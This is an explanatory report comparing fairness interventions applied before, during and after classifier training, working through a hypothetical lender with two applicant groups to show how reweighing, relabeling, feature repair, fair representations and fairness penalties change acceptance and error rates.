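# Fairness interventions before, during and after model training, compared on flexibility, auditability and risk of harm

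## The three stages of intervention and a lending example

A fairness intervention changes a predictive system so that its decisions or errors differ less between groups, such as sexes or races. Banks, employers, courts and social services use predictive systems to estimate who will repay a loan, suit a job, commit another crime or come to harm. Developers can intervene at three stages. Pre-processing alters the data the system learns from, in-processing alters the learning procedure, and post-processing alters only the finished model's outputs. This division dates back to data-mining research from around 2010, and most surveys and software in the field still follow it.

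### How a classifier reaches a decision

Most of the systems this report covers are classifiers, programs that predict a yes-or-no outcome from what an organization already knows about a person. For example, a lender may have records of past borrowers, each containing features, such as income and credit history, and a label for whether the borrower repaid. A training algorithm searches for a function of the features that fits the labels, using a loss (a formula that assigns a penalty to each mistake) to compare candidate functions. The resulting function gives each new applicant a score, usually an estimate of the probability of repayment, and the lender accepts everyone whose score exceeds a threshold.

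The right threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, shows that if a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection cost the same, the rule with the fewest expected errors accepts everyone whose probability of the good outcome is above one half. Real lenders rarely face equal costs, since a default can lose the principal while a good loan earns only the interest. In the chapter's example, a bad loan loses six times what a good loan earns, so the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 6/7, or about 0.86.

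No step in this procedure refers to groups, yet it routinely produces different acceptance rates for them. Sometimes the labels are at fault. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes an employment bureau that records a match as successful whenever the company hires the candidate. If companies have been favoring Caucasian men for senior posts, a model trained on those records will reproduce that preference. Sometimes the data contain few examples from one group. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) attributes an Amazon recruitment tool's bias against women to the small number of women the company had previously hired. Sometimes the outcome itself is more common in one group than in another. When these base rates (the share of each group that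 has the outcome) differ, even a perfect estimate of every person's probability leads to unequal results.

Deleting the group attribute, meaning the characteristic (such as sex or race) across which someone compares outcomes, mostly fails as a remedy for discrimination. The field more or less began with that observation. *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) showed that a dataset without the offending attributes can still yield discriminatory rules once someone combines it with background knowledge. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010) gives a worked example. Suppose a rule that doesn't mention race puts residents of one New York neighborhood in the bad credit class 95% of the time, and census data show that 80% of the residents are Black. Of every 100 residents, 80 are Black and only 5 escape the bad class.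 Even if all five are Black, 75 of the 80 Black residents, or about 94%, are in the bad class, compared with 25% of people in the city as a whole.

The neighborhood in that example is a proxy, a feature that reveals group membership indirectly. According to *Classification*, many features that each correlate very slightly with sex can also predict it well together, as happens with an ordinary browsing history. A model that would have used the deleted attribute can infer it from the remaining features and learn essentially the same function.

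### Two groups of a thousand applicants

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to the same lender. Each applicant has one of four true probabilities of repaying, and the lender's score equals that probability exactly. This assumption favors the lender by ruling out biased labels and sparse data, so any inequality comes from how repayment probabilities are distributed in each group.

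| Repayment probability | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Decision at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | reject |
| 0.45 | 200 | 200 | reject |
| 0.55 | 200 | 200 | accept |
| 0.8 | 400 | 200 | accept |

The expected number of people who would repay is each row's probability times its headcount, summed over the four rows. For A it is 40 + 90 + 110 + 320 = 560, a base rate of 56%. For B it is 80 + 90 + 110 + 160 = 440, a base rate of 44%.

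With one threshold of 0.5 for everybody, the lender accepts the bottom two rows of the table. That means 600 people in A, of whom 110 + 320 = 430 would repay, and 400 people in B, of whom 110 + 160 = 270 would repay. Two kinds of error rate follow. The true positive rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender accepts. The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom it accepts. ("Positive" means repayment throughout. Some credit models use the word for default, which swaps the two kinds of error and confuses many readers of this literature.)

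| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 400 / 1,000 = 40% |
| True positive rate | 430 / 560 = 76.8% | 270 / 440 = 61.4% |
| False positive rate | 170 / 440 = 38.6% | 130 / 560 = 23.2% |
| Expected accuracy | (430 + 270) / 1,000 = 70% | (270 + 430) / 1,000 = 70% |

Accuracy counts both the repayers the lender accepts and the defaulters it rejects. It is 70% in each group, so a manager who compared only accuracy by group would find no difference to investigate.

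The true positive rates differ even though the lender applies one rule to everybody. The rule is group-blind, meaning that the lender ignores group membership and gives the same answer to any two applicants with the same probability of repayment. A rule that uses group membership is group-aware. The gap appears because the applicants in A who would repay tend to have higher probabilities. Of A's 560 such applicants, 320 are in the 0.8 row, well above the threshold, compared with 160 of B's 440. A larger share of B's would-be repayers fall below the threshold, so the lender rejects them even though they would have repaid.

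The threshold of 0.5 is a convenience. At the six-to-one cost ratio above, the lender would refuse all 2,000 applicants.

### Three fairness criteria and their conflict

Whether the lender's results are unfair, and which number ought to change, depends on the criterion. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for "accepted", $Y=1$ for "would repay" and $G$ for the group. Demographic parity asks for equal acceptance rates:

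$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

Equal opportunity asks for equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The second condition is the same equation with $Y=0$. The lender fails all three criteria, with gaps of 20 percentage points in acceptance rates and 15.4 points in each of the two error rates.

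The usual argument for demographic parity is that all groups have an equal claim to the good being distributed. But *Classification* describes a hypothetical company that satisfies parity by hiring from two groups at the same rate, while choosing diligently from one and carelessly from the other. The carelessly chosen hires do worse, and their group acquires a bad track record. The two error-rate criteria avoid this problem by comparing people who have the same label, and they draw attention to who bears the burden of mistakes. However, they treat the label as a measure of merit, which is a poor idea where the label reflects past injustice. Critics also object that when base rates differ, equalizing error rates makes the predictions for some group worse than they could have been.

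Nor can a developer simply ask for everything. A group's acceptance rate is a mixture of its two error rates, weighted by its base rate $p$:

$$\text{acceptance rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$$

Suppose equalized odds holds, so TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives an acceptance-rate gap of $(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(p_A-p_B)$. In the lending example $p_A-p_B$ is 0.12, so the gap is zero only if TPR equals FPR. The lender would then accept repayers and defaulters at the same rate, and the score would be worthless. *Classification* proves a version of this result for scores in general when the outcome takes only two values. With three or more values, the result can fail.

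Equal opportunity is less strict because it doesn't constrain false positive rates, and it can be satisfied alongside demographic parity. The example lender could satisfy both by accepting applicants in descending order of their chance of repaying until it had about 744 from each group. The true positive rate would then be 88.4% in both groups. But the lender would have to accept some applicants from B with a 0.2 chance of repaying, and expected accuracy would drop from 70% to about 64%. A conflict between two criteria can therefore mean that they are incompatible, or only that satisfying both greatly reduces accuracy.

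A further criterion, calibration by group, requires a given score to mean the same thing in each group. For example, 55% of the people who score 0.55 should repay, whichever group they come from. The lender's score is calibrated by construction, and ordinary training tends to produce something close to calibration without an explicit constraint. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, calibration and equalized odds cannot both hold except in degenerate cases. This conflict was at the center of a well-known public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica objected that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. Northpointe, its maker, replied that the scores were calibrated.

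Real credit data show much the same pattern as the toy population, but more strongly. *Classification* uses Federal Reserve statistics from 2003 that link credit scores, race and later repayment for 174,047 people to calculate the effects of different threshold policies. If the lender sets thresholds only to maximize profit, the true positive rate for Asian borrowers is twice that for Black borrowers. If it instead accepts an equal share of every group, the false positive rate for Black borrowers is more than three times that for Asian borrowers. Because the data are aggregate statistics, the analysis can only adjust thresholds, not retrain the score, so it may overstate the drawbacks of each criterion.

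Psychologists who studied educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s worked through most of the fairness criteria now used in machine learning. In 1971 one of these psychologists, Richard Darlington, argued that four of the criteria were incompatible outside special cases. That same year, Robert Thorndike proposed setting different cut-offs for different groups, which would now be called post-processing.

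### Before, during and after training

The three stages got their names in the "related work" pages of a paper by Ruggieri and colleagues on detecting discrimination in past decisions. They listed three "non–mutually exclusive" strategies for training a classifier that does not discriminate, even when its training data do. The first was to clean the training data with techniques borrowed from database privacy. As an example, they cited earlier work by Kamiran and Calders, who had deliberately distorted a training set. The second was to build a measure of discrimination into the learning algorithm, for which they gave no example. The third was to correct the model after training. Their example was *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*, in which Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009) took a classifier made of if-then rules and altered the confidence attached to the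 discriminatory ones.

Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Discrimination Prevention Methods*, treated the list as a taxonomy and credited it to the 2010 paper. They filled the empty middle category, in-processing, with a naive Bayes classifier and a decision-tree learner, both modified to avoid discriminatory rules. They also pointed out that a developer can train any standard algorithm on data cleaned by pre-processing, while in-processing requires a special-purpose one. This practical difference has influenced the debate ever since.

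Software toolkits then standardized the vocabulary for practitioners. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues introduced IBM's open-source toolkit in *AI Fairness 360* (2018), with more than 71 bias metrics and nine mitigation algorithms. The toolkit presents "fair pre-processing", "fair in-processing" and "fair post-processing" as the three main paths to fair predictions. Fairlearn, the other toolkit that *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) describes, began at Microsoft Research and is now a community project. By 2020, Caton and Haas called the three-stage scheme the "widely accepted framework" in *Fairness in Machine Learning*.

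Research is spread unevenly across the three stages. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 341 publications on methods for tabular data and found pre-processing in 123, in-processing in 212 and post-processing in only 56. (The counts add up to more than 341 because some publications combine stages.) In-processing, for which Ruggieri and colleagues had no example in 2010, is now by far the largest category. These counts reflect what researchers like to publish and are little evidence of what organizations use or what works.

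In the lending example, a developer using pre-processing might give some past borrowers more weight than others before training begins. A developer using in-processing might add a penalty to the loss that grows with the gap between groups A and B. A developer using post-processing would leave the score unchanged and move the threshold for one or both groups. All three methods can produce the same decision rule, which is a reason not to read too much into the labels.

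The borders are also porous. Weights are the clearest case. Training on weighted examples means minimizing

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $w_i$ its weight. A developer can store the $w_i$ as an extra column in the dataset or write them into the loss function, and the algorithm minimizes the same sum either way. Kamiran and Calders, whose reweighing method gives training examples weights that remove the statistical link between group and label, file it under pre-processing and also remark that it is an instance of cost-sensitive learning, in which some errors simply cost more than others. For algorithms that cannot accept weights, they duplicate some records and drop others, and at that point the method looks like plain data editing again. By convention reweighing counts as pre-processing, since the developer can compute the weights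 before any training starts.

Some decision tree methods are similarly hard to place between in-processing and post-processing. In 2010 Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy published a tree learner that accounts for discrimination while growing the tree and can also relabel the leaves, where the tree assigns its decisions. Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer class it as in-processing. Waller and colleagues list it under both methods that change the training algorithm and methods that change a system's decisions. They also mention a proposed intermediate category, "intra-processing", for methods that adjust a trained model but need some knowledge of its internal workings. Bellamy and colleagues avoid the question in their code, where all three kinds of algorithm take in one dataset and return another.

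The best reason to keep the three stages, despite their soft boundaries, is practical. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) attribute the scheme's popularity to its link with the constraints developers face on data, retraining costs and regulation. A bank that buys its credit scores from a vendor, for example, cannot change how the model is trained. The stage indicates who must do the work and what they need access to, even where it does not determine the result.

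### Flexibility, auditability and risk of harm

People argue over those practical differences when they recommend one stage over another, but they often use the same word in different senses, especially "flexible". Caton and Haas report the argument that pre-processing is the most flexible part of the pipeline because it makes no assumption about which model comes next. A few lines later, they call post-processing one of the most flexible approaches because it needs only the predictions and the group attribute. Both claims are reasonable, but they use different senses of "flexible". Here, flexibility means both how many models, fairness criteria and circumstances a method can serve and how little access it needs. A method can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

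Auditability is how well someone outside the development team can check what the developers did and whether it worked. The second check can require little information. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, every criterion above depends only on how many people fall into each combination of group, decision and outcome. An auditor who has these eight counts doesn't need to examine the model. But the counts don't show what caused a disparity, because a spiteful loan officer and an unequal society can produce the same table.

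True positive rates are also hard to measure in practice, because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The estimates are also noisy when groups are small. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) centers its critique of standard audits on this problem, since those audits tend to compare a single figure with a fixed limit. In the lending example, with 1,000 applicants per group, the 15-point gap in true positive rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 per group, the standard error is about 13 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

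Risk of harm is the chance that an intervention leaves identifiable people or groups worse off than under the unadjusted system, in which the lender accepts 600 people from A and 400 from B. To reach demographic parity, the lender could accept 200 more people from B or refuse 200 of the people it now accepts from A. Either change reduces the gap in acceptance rates from 20 points to zero. The second is leveling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. The first seems less harmful, but it may still hurt some borrowers. The next 200 people in group B each have a 0.45 chance of repaying, so about 110 of them would default, which could damage their credit records and their chances of a later loan.

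## The case for changing the data

*AI Fairness* (Mahoney, Varshney and Hind, 2020), a short guide from IBM, calls pre-processing the optimal time to intervene because "most bias is intrinsic to the data". The employment bureau whose records favor Caucasian men is an obvious example. Kamiran and Calders describe another that involves no prejudice. Several researchers, each in a different region, survey hospital patients and answer vague questions such as whether the patient is anxious. If the researcher in Eindhoven says yes more readily than the others, a model trained on the pooled answers will learn that people in Eindhoven are unusually anxious. No algorithm can find this mistake in the pooled answers, because each region had only one researcher, but someone who knows how the team collected the data can correct it.

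This view also changes how to interpret a loss of accuracy, because developers measure accuracy against recorded labels that may be biased. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) points out that lower accuracy may be the desired result if the original model accurately reproduced past discrimination.

Nielsen (2020) reports in *Practical Fairness* that many people regard pre-processing as the most flexible intervention, because naive or careless users can do less damage with a dataset once the discrimination has already been removed. Nielsen also finds some of these methods easier to inspect, and notes that developers can measure their effect both in the data and in the model's predictions.

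Researchers have designed methods around that careless user. In *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), an impartial party transforms the data and vendors then train whatever classifiers they like on the result. In *Provably Fair Representations* (2017), a data producer cleans the data and a data user sees only the cleaned version. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferrable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes the risk that a vendor buys data for targeted advertising and shows disadvantaged groups ads for worse credit or lower-paid jobs. In all these settings, the vendor controls the model and may have no interest in making it fair. The data owner can act only before handing the data over, which is probably the best argument for pre-processing.

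### Changing the labels or their weights

The oldest methods alter what the training data imply about each group's outcomes. Kamiran and Calders call one of them "massaging", though most later authors call it relabeling. The developer first trains a ranker, an ordinary model that scores everyone in the training set. The next step is to list the people in the disadvantaged group who have the bad label, highest score first, and the people in the advantaged group who have the good label, lowest score first. The developer then flips the labels of the top $M$ people on each list, where

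$$M = \frac{(p_A-p_B)\,n_A\,n_B}{n_A+n_B}$$

and $p$ and $n$ are each group's base rate and size. Flipping equal numbers in both directions keeps the total number of good labels the same. The scores serve to pick out borderline people, whom Kamiran and Calders consider the likeliest to have lost or gained from discrimination, and whose new labels should do the least harm to accuracy.

In their example, a company accepted four of five male applicants and two of five female ones, so $M$ is $0.4 \times 25/10 = 1$. Changing one rejected woman's label to "accepted" and one accepted man's to "rejected" leaves both groups at three out of five. When $M$ isn't a whole number, the method rounds up, which can reverse the gap in a tiny dataset. *Pre-processing Algorithms*, an online teaching text, gives an example in which five of six citizens and one of four noncitizens have the good label. The formula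 gives 1.4, so the method flips two labels in each group, leaving citizens at 3/6 and noncitizens at 3/4. With thousands of records, the rounding hardly matters.

Relabeling means writing down outcomes that didn't happen, and its inventors admit that it is "rather intrusive". Reweighing leaves every record as it was and gives each combination of group and label a weight:

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\;Y=y)}$$

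The numerator is how often the combination would occur if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how often it does occur. In the hiring example, half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were accepted, so accepted women would make up 30% of the data if gender and acceptance were unrelated. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Accepted men each get 0.75, rejected women 0.67, and the one rejected man 2.

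A variant, preferential sampling, balances the data by duplicating and deleting records near the border between acceptance and rejection. Kamiran and Calders tested all of these methods on a census dataset of 48,842 people, leaving the test data unmodified. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000, and the share of high earners is 19.5 percentage points larger among men than among women. A nearest-neighbor model, which classifies each person by the seven most similar records, had a gap of 17.9 points in its predictions without any correction and 0.1 points after preferential sampling. For a decision tree, the gap fell from 16.5 to 3.3 points and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Reweighing did worse than relabeling and preferential sampling, but better than the baseline of deleting sex and the features most correlated with it.

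*Handling Conditional Discrimination*, a later paper by the inventors of these methods, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, criticizes existing techniques for trying to remove the whole gap, even though other attributes, such as education level, may explain part of it. Kamiran and Calders had already given the example of a car insurer that turns away drivers with several past accidents. If more men than women have such records, the insurer will turn away more men, which they consider acceptable. Anyone who equalizes the base rates is treating the whole difference as illegitimate, perhaps without noticing.

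### Changing the features

Feldman and colleagues keep the labels and change the features. Their method, known in toolkits as the disparate impact remover, is named after the American legal doctrine that a seemingly neutral practice can be discriminatory if its outcomes differ widely between groups. They use a version of the US employment regulator's 80% guideline, in which a practice fails if one group's acceptance rate is no more than 80% of another's. The lender in the running example would fail because its 40% acceptance rate for one group is only two-thirds of the 60% rate for the other.

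The repair takes one numerical feature at a time. The developer ranks people within their own group and replaces each value with the median of the groups' values at that rank. For two groups this is the midpoint. In an invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. The order within each group survives, but the repaired score no longer gives any hint of the person's sex. A developer who finds this too drastic can move each value only part of the way, by a fraction $\lambda$:

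$$x_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda\,x_{\text{repaired}}$$

A full repair reduces accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. On the census data, it lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy rates for the two labels) from about 74% to 72%. On 1,000 German credit records, with age as the group attribute, balanced accuracy fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance. The method also can't handle unordered categories, so Feldman and colleagues dropped those features beforehand.

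Repairing features separately has a subtler weakness, because the groups can still differ in how those features combine. Suppose income and debt rise together in one group, but debt falls as income rises in the other. After the repair, each feature has the same distribution in both groups, but a person with high income and high debt still probably belongs to the first group.

Fair representations deal with the whole record at once. A fair representation is a transformed version of the features meant to carry little or no information about group membership. Zemel and colleagues describe each person by their resemblance to a set of prototypes, artificial people who each stand for a cluster of real ones. Person $x$ belongs to prototype $k$, located at $v_k$, with probability

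$$P(Z=k \mid x)=\frac{e^{-d(x,v_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(x,v_j)}}$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. The algorithm places the prototypes so as to minimize a sum of three penalties:

$$L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y$$

$L_z$ grows with the difference between the groups' average probabilities of belonging to each prototype. $L_x$ measures the error in reconstructing the original features from the prototypes, and $L_y$ measures the error in predicting the label. The developer chooses the coefficients of the three terms, and so decides how much information to sacrifice for parity.

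That choice can go badly wrong. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, ran four pre-processing methods on standard datasets and compared the data before and after. In their runs, the learned fair representations method cut the positive labels in the COMPAS data from 2,795 to 161, out of 5,278 people, and made all 1,000 labels in the German credit data positive. This removed the gap between groups, but also nearly everything a model could have learned. Other coefficients might have avoided this, but the result fits a warning from Mahoney and colleagues that data can be biased in such complex ways that an algorithm struggles to produce a version that is both accurate and unbiased.

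Oldfield and colleagues also report that feature repair had little or no effect, since the gap in the census data was 19.5 points before and after. This is a poor test of the method. They measured the gap in the labels, which feature repair doesn't change, so it would have stayed the same however well the repair worked.

### A guarantee for every later model

The claim that a corrected dataset serves any later model has a proof behind it, provided that the correction is to the features. *Classification* derives it from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let $Z$ be the transformed features, $G$ the group and $f$ any model that receives only $Z$. Then

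$$I(G;\,f(Z)) \;\le\; I(G;\,Z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Calculating something from $Z$ can't add information about $G$ that $Z$ lacked. If $Z$ is independent of the group, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side is too, and the model accepts both groups at the same rate. It doesn't matter who trained the model or what they wanted it to predict. This is exactly what a data owner who distrusts the vendor would want.

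The theorem applies to the features a model receives when it makes a decision, so the lender has to transform each new applicant's data just as it transformed the training records. In the lending example, suppose the only feature is the score and the lender repairs it, breaking ties at random. The repaired score takes the values 0.8, 0.675, 0.5, 0.325 and 0.2, with 200 people from each group at each value. Each value is also the average repayment probability of the people who hold it. If the lender trains a model on this data and accepts applicants whose predicted repayment probability is above 0.5, it will accept the top two fifths of each group. Demographic parity holds exactly, and expected accuracy falls only from 70% to 69%. But if the lender gives the same model the applicants' original scores, the model accepts 60% of A and 40% of B, the same rates as without the repair.

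To repair a new applicant's score, the lender must know which group's ranking to use. The system as a whole therefore uses the group attribute, even though the final model never receives it.

The independence also has to be complete. The penalty in Zemel and colleagues compares only the groups' averages, and equal averages don't ensure equal acceptance rates under every model. If everyone in one group has a value of 0.5, while half of the other group has 0.2 and half has 0.8, the averages match, but a threshold of 0.6 accepts nobody from the first group and half of the second. A vendor can also undo the guarantee by joining the cleaned records to other data, such as addresses. The guarantee is demographic parity, which rules out equalized odds for any useful model when base rates differ.

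### Why balanced data can produce unbalanced decisions

The theorem doesn't apply to relabeling or reweighing, because they leave the features unchanged. Kamiran and Calders wrote only that a model trained on discrimination-free data is "likely" to make less discriminatory predictions, and relied on experiments to confirm it. The documentation of AIF360, IBM's toolkit, describes reweighing as a way "to ensure fairness before classification". That is true if one reads "before" strictly, since the weights balance the training data but don't guarantee fair decisions.

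Suppose the lender in the lending example trains on 2,000 past borrowers with the same makeup as its applicants. Half belong to each group and half repaid, so every numerator in the weight formula is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Group A's repayers are 560 of the 2,000, or 0.28, so their weight is 0.25/0.28 = 0.893.

| | Borrowers | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 560 | 0.893 | 500 |
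| A, defaulted | 440 | 1.136 | 500 |
| B, repaid | 440 | 1.136 | 500 |
| B, defaulted | 560 | 0.893 | 500 |

Both weighted base rates are now 50%, so the training data are balanced. If the model is group-aware and fits these weighted data exactly, it estimates repayment separately for each group at each score. Of the 200 people in A with a score of 0.55, 110 repaid and 90 defaulted. Weighting changes those counts to 98 and 102, so the model estimates a 49% chance of repayment and the lender rejects them all. In B, weighting changes the counts at a score of 0.45 from 90 repayers and 110 defaulters to 102 and 98. The model's estimate for this group is 51%, so the lender accepts them. The lender now accepts 40% of A and 60% of B, so the gap is still 20 points, but with the groups reversed.

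Here the weights have the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each group at its own base rate, 0.56 for A and 0.44 for B. These thresholds don't ensure equal acceptance rates, because a base rate is a group's average repayment probability, and that average doesn't determine how many people are above the threshold. In this population, 200 people in each group are just above the threshold and 200 are just below it, so a small shift changes many decisions.

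A group-blind model has the opposite problem, which is that the weights barely change its estimates. It pools the two groups at each score. At scores of 0.45 and 0.55, the groups are the same size, so the weights cancel out and the estimates stay the same. The estimate for a score of 0.2 rises to about 0.21, and the estimate for 0.8 falls to about 0.79. None crosses 0.5, so the lender still accepts 60% of A and 40% of B.

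Relabeling doesn't help this lender either. The formula for $M$ gives 60, so the method relabels 60 people in each group. In B, these are the highest-scoring defaulters, the 40 with a score of 0.8 and 20 of those with 0.55, whom the lender would accept anyway. In A, they are the lowest-scoring repayers, with scores of 0.2 or 0.45, whom it would reject anyway. Both base rates become 50%, but even a group-aware model makes the same decisions as before. The method treats the highest-scoring people with bad labels as borderline cases. That is reasonable when the ranker separates good from bad outcomes well, but repayment in this population is too unpredictable for that.

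The same methods probably worked so well on the census data largely because of proxies. The census features include a relationship category with the values "husband" and "wife", so a model without the sex column can still treat men and women differently. Kamiran and Calders got very similar results whether or not the model could use sex when predicting, as one would expect if other features carried the same information. Proxies make deleting a group attribute ineffective, but they also let a group-blind model respond to reweighing. A real model with partial proxies would fall somewhere between the lender's two extremes.

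The effect of changing the data also depends on the algorithm trained on it. Kamiran and Calders relabeled the census data and then trained nearest-neighbor models that based each prediction on 1 to 19 similar records. Using more records made the models more accurate but left a larger gap. They conclude that the correction carries over best to unstable algorithms, which react strongly to small changes in the data. The same corrected dataset therefore leads to different amounts of unfairness depending on what the next user does with it. This weakens the main attraction of the approach, which is protection against the next user. Oldfield and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. Reweighing brought the gap in the census labels to zero, but a logistic regression (a simple, standard classifier) trained on the reweighed data still had gaps that varied with the threshold, though most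 were smaller than before.

### Tuning the weights against outcomes

If the formula's weights don't reliably produce balanced decisions, a developer can search for weights that do. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) use a genetic algorithm for this search in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*. A genetic algorithm improves a population of candidate solutions by selection, recombination and random mutation. Here, each candidate is a list of weights, one for every combination of group and label, so a single two-valued group attribute needs only four. The algorithm trains a model with each candidate's weights, measures the model's accuracy and the gap between groups on held-out data, and creates the next generation from the best performers. With 20 candidates and 50 generations, one search takes 1,000 evaluations.

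They compared the evolved weights with the standard formula and with equal weights on 11 datasets, using random forests (models that combine many decision trees). For each method, they collected the models on the Pareto frontier, where accuracy cannot rise without a larger gap between groups, and measured the area that frontier covered. With accuracy and demographic parity as the goals, the evolved weights did significantly better than both alternatives on 10 of the 11 datasets. When the fairness goal was to keep each group's false negative rate (the share of deserving people whom the model rejects) close to the average, the evolved weights beat both alternatives significantly on only two. Across all the datasets, the standard formula did not differ significantly from equal weights under either fairness goal.

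That last result exaggerates the weakness of reweighing. A method scores higher on this measure if it offers many different trade-offs, which gave the evolved weights an advantage. The reweighing formula produces only one set of weights, so its 1,000 models differed only in their random seeds. Still, if the formula reliably improved the balance between accuracy and parity, the results should have shown some sign of it.

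For the example lender, tuning helps only if the model is group-aware. No choice of the four weights can close the gap in a group-blind model that uses only the score, because at every cut-off between two neighboring scores the model accepts 20 percentage points more of A than of B. A group-aware lender has two easy solutions. It can apply the formula's weights to A alone and accept 40% of each group, or to B alone and accept 60% of each. Expected accuracy is 69% either way. The first solution is leveling down, but a search based only on accuracy and demographic parity would rate the two equally. Saini and colleagues recognize that a model can improve its demographic parity by making worse predictions for everyone.

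Tuning also gives up much of what made pre-processing attractive. The weights suit the model used in the search, and finding them requires access to that model and enough computing power to retrain it hundreds of times. A data owner can't do this for an unknown vendor, and a vendor that switches models has to repeat the search.

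## The case for building fairness into training

In-processing lets the training algorithm weigh fairness against accuracy at every step. A genetic search over weights measures fairness only after each training run ends, so it has to retrain the model hundreds of times. According to *Classification*, in-processing can lead to the highest utility because the developer optimizes the classifier with the chosen criterion in mind. However, developers need the raw data and the training pipeline, and most in-processing methods suit only particular kinds of models or objectives.

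The best argument for intervening during training is that fairness can still influence which features the model uses. Suppose a lender can add one of two questions to its application form. With the first, the model classifies 72% of applicants correctly and the gap in acceptance rates between groups is 20 points. With the second, it classifies 71% correctly and the gap is 4 points. Ordinary training favors the first question because it gives higher accuracy. An objective that also counts the gap can favor the second, losing one point of accuracy to reduce the gap by 16 points. If the developer waits until the model is finished, the score won't include the answers to the second question, and changing the thresholds can't add that information.

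The other advantage is that the developer needs the group attribute only during training, to calculate the gap. The finished model can run without it, so a lender can use this approach even if it has group data on past borrowers but not on new applicants.

### What a penalty does to the example lender

The simplest in-processing method adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\min_f\;\; \text{error}(f)+\lambda\,\big[\text{acceptance rate in A}-\text{acceptance rate in B}\big]$$

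The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the algorithm trades for a given reduction in the gap. When $\lambda = 0$, the method is ordinary training. Alternatively, the developer can use a constraint, minimizing the error subject to $|\text{gap}|\le\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest gap the developer will allow.

The example lender has 1,000 applicants in each group. Accepting someone with repayment probability $p$ instead of rejecting them changes the expected error rate by $(1-2p)/2{,}000$. If the person is in A, acceptance also adds $\lambda/1{,}000$ to the penalty, so accepting them is worthwhile only if $p$ exceeds $0.5+\lambda$. Accepting someone in B lowers the penalty by the same amount, so the threshold is $0.5-\lambda$.

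| Rule | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ just below 0.05 | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| $\lambda$ just above 0.05 | 40% | 60% | 68% |
| Equal random mixture of the two | 50% | 50% | 69% |

Raising $\lambda$ from zero changes nothing until it passes 0.05. Then the lender rejects everyone in A with a score of 0.55 and accepts everyone in B with a score of 0.45, which reverses the gap. To close the gap, the lender can toss a coin for each applicant to choose between the rules before and after this change. It then accepts half of each group, with an expected accuracy of 69%, the highest possible here for any rule with equal acceptance rates. The coin toss affects only the 200 people in A with a score of 0.55 and the 200 in B with a score of 0.45, because the two rules agree about everyone else.

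Randomness isn't necessary, since the two rules that tuned weights can produce (accepting 40% of both groups, or 60% of both) are just as accurate. However, in the penalized problem, these rules tie with the two lopsided rules when $\lambda$ is exactly 0.05 and are worse than one of them at every other value, so a developer who tries different values of $\lambda$ will probably never find them.

The jump is so large because 200 people share each score. With a finely graded score, moving a threshold would affect only a few people at a time. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) shows that the most accurate fair rule may need randomization when a real share of people fall exactly on the boundary, as can happen with discrete features.

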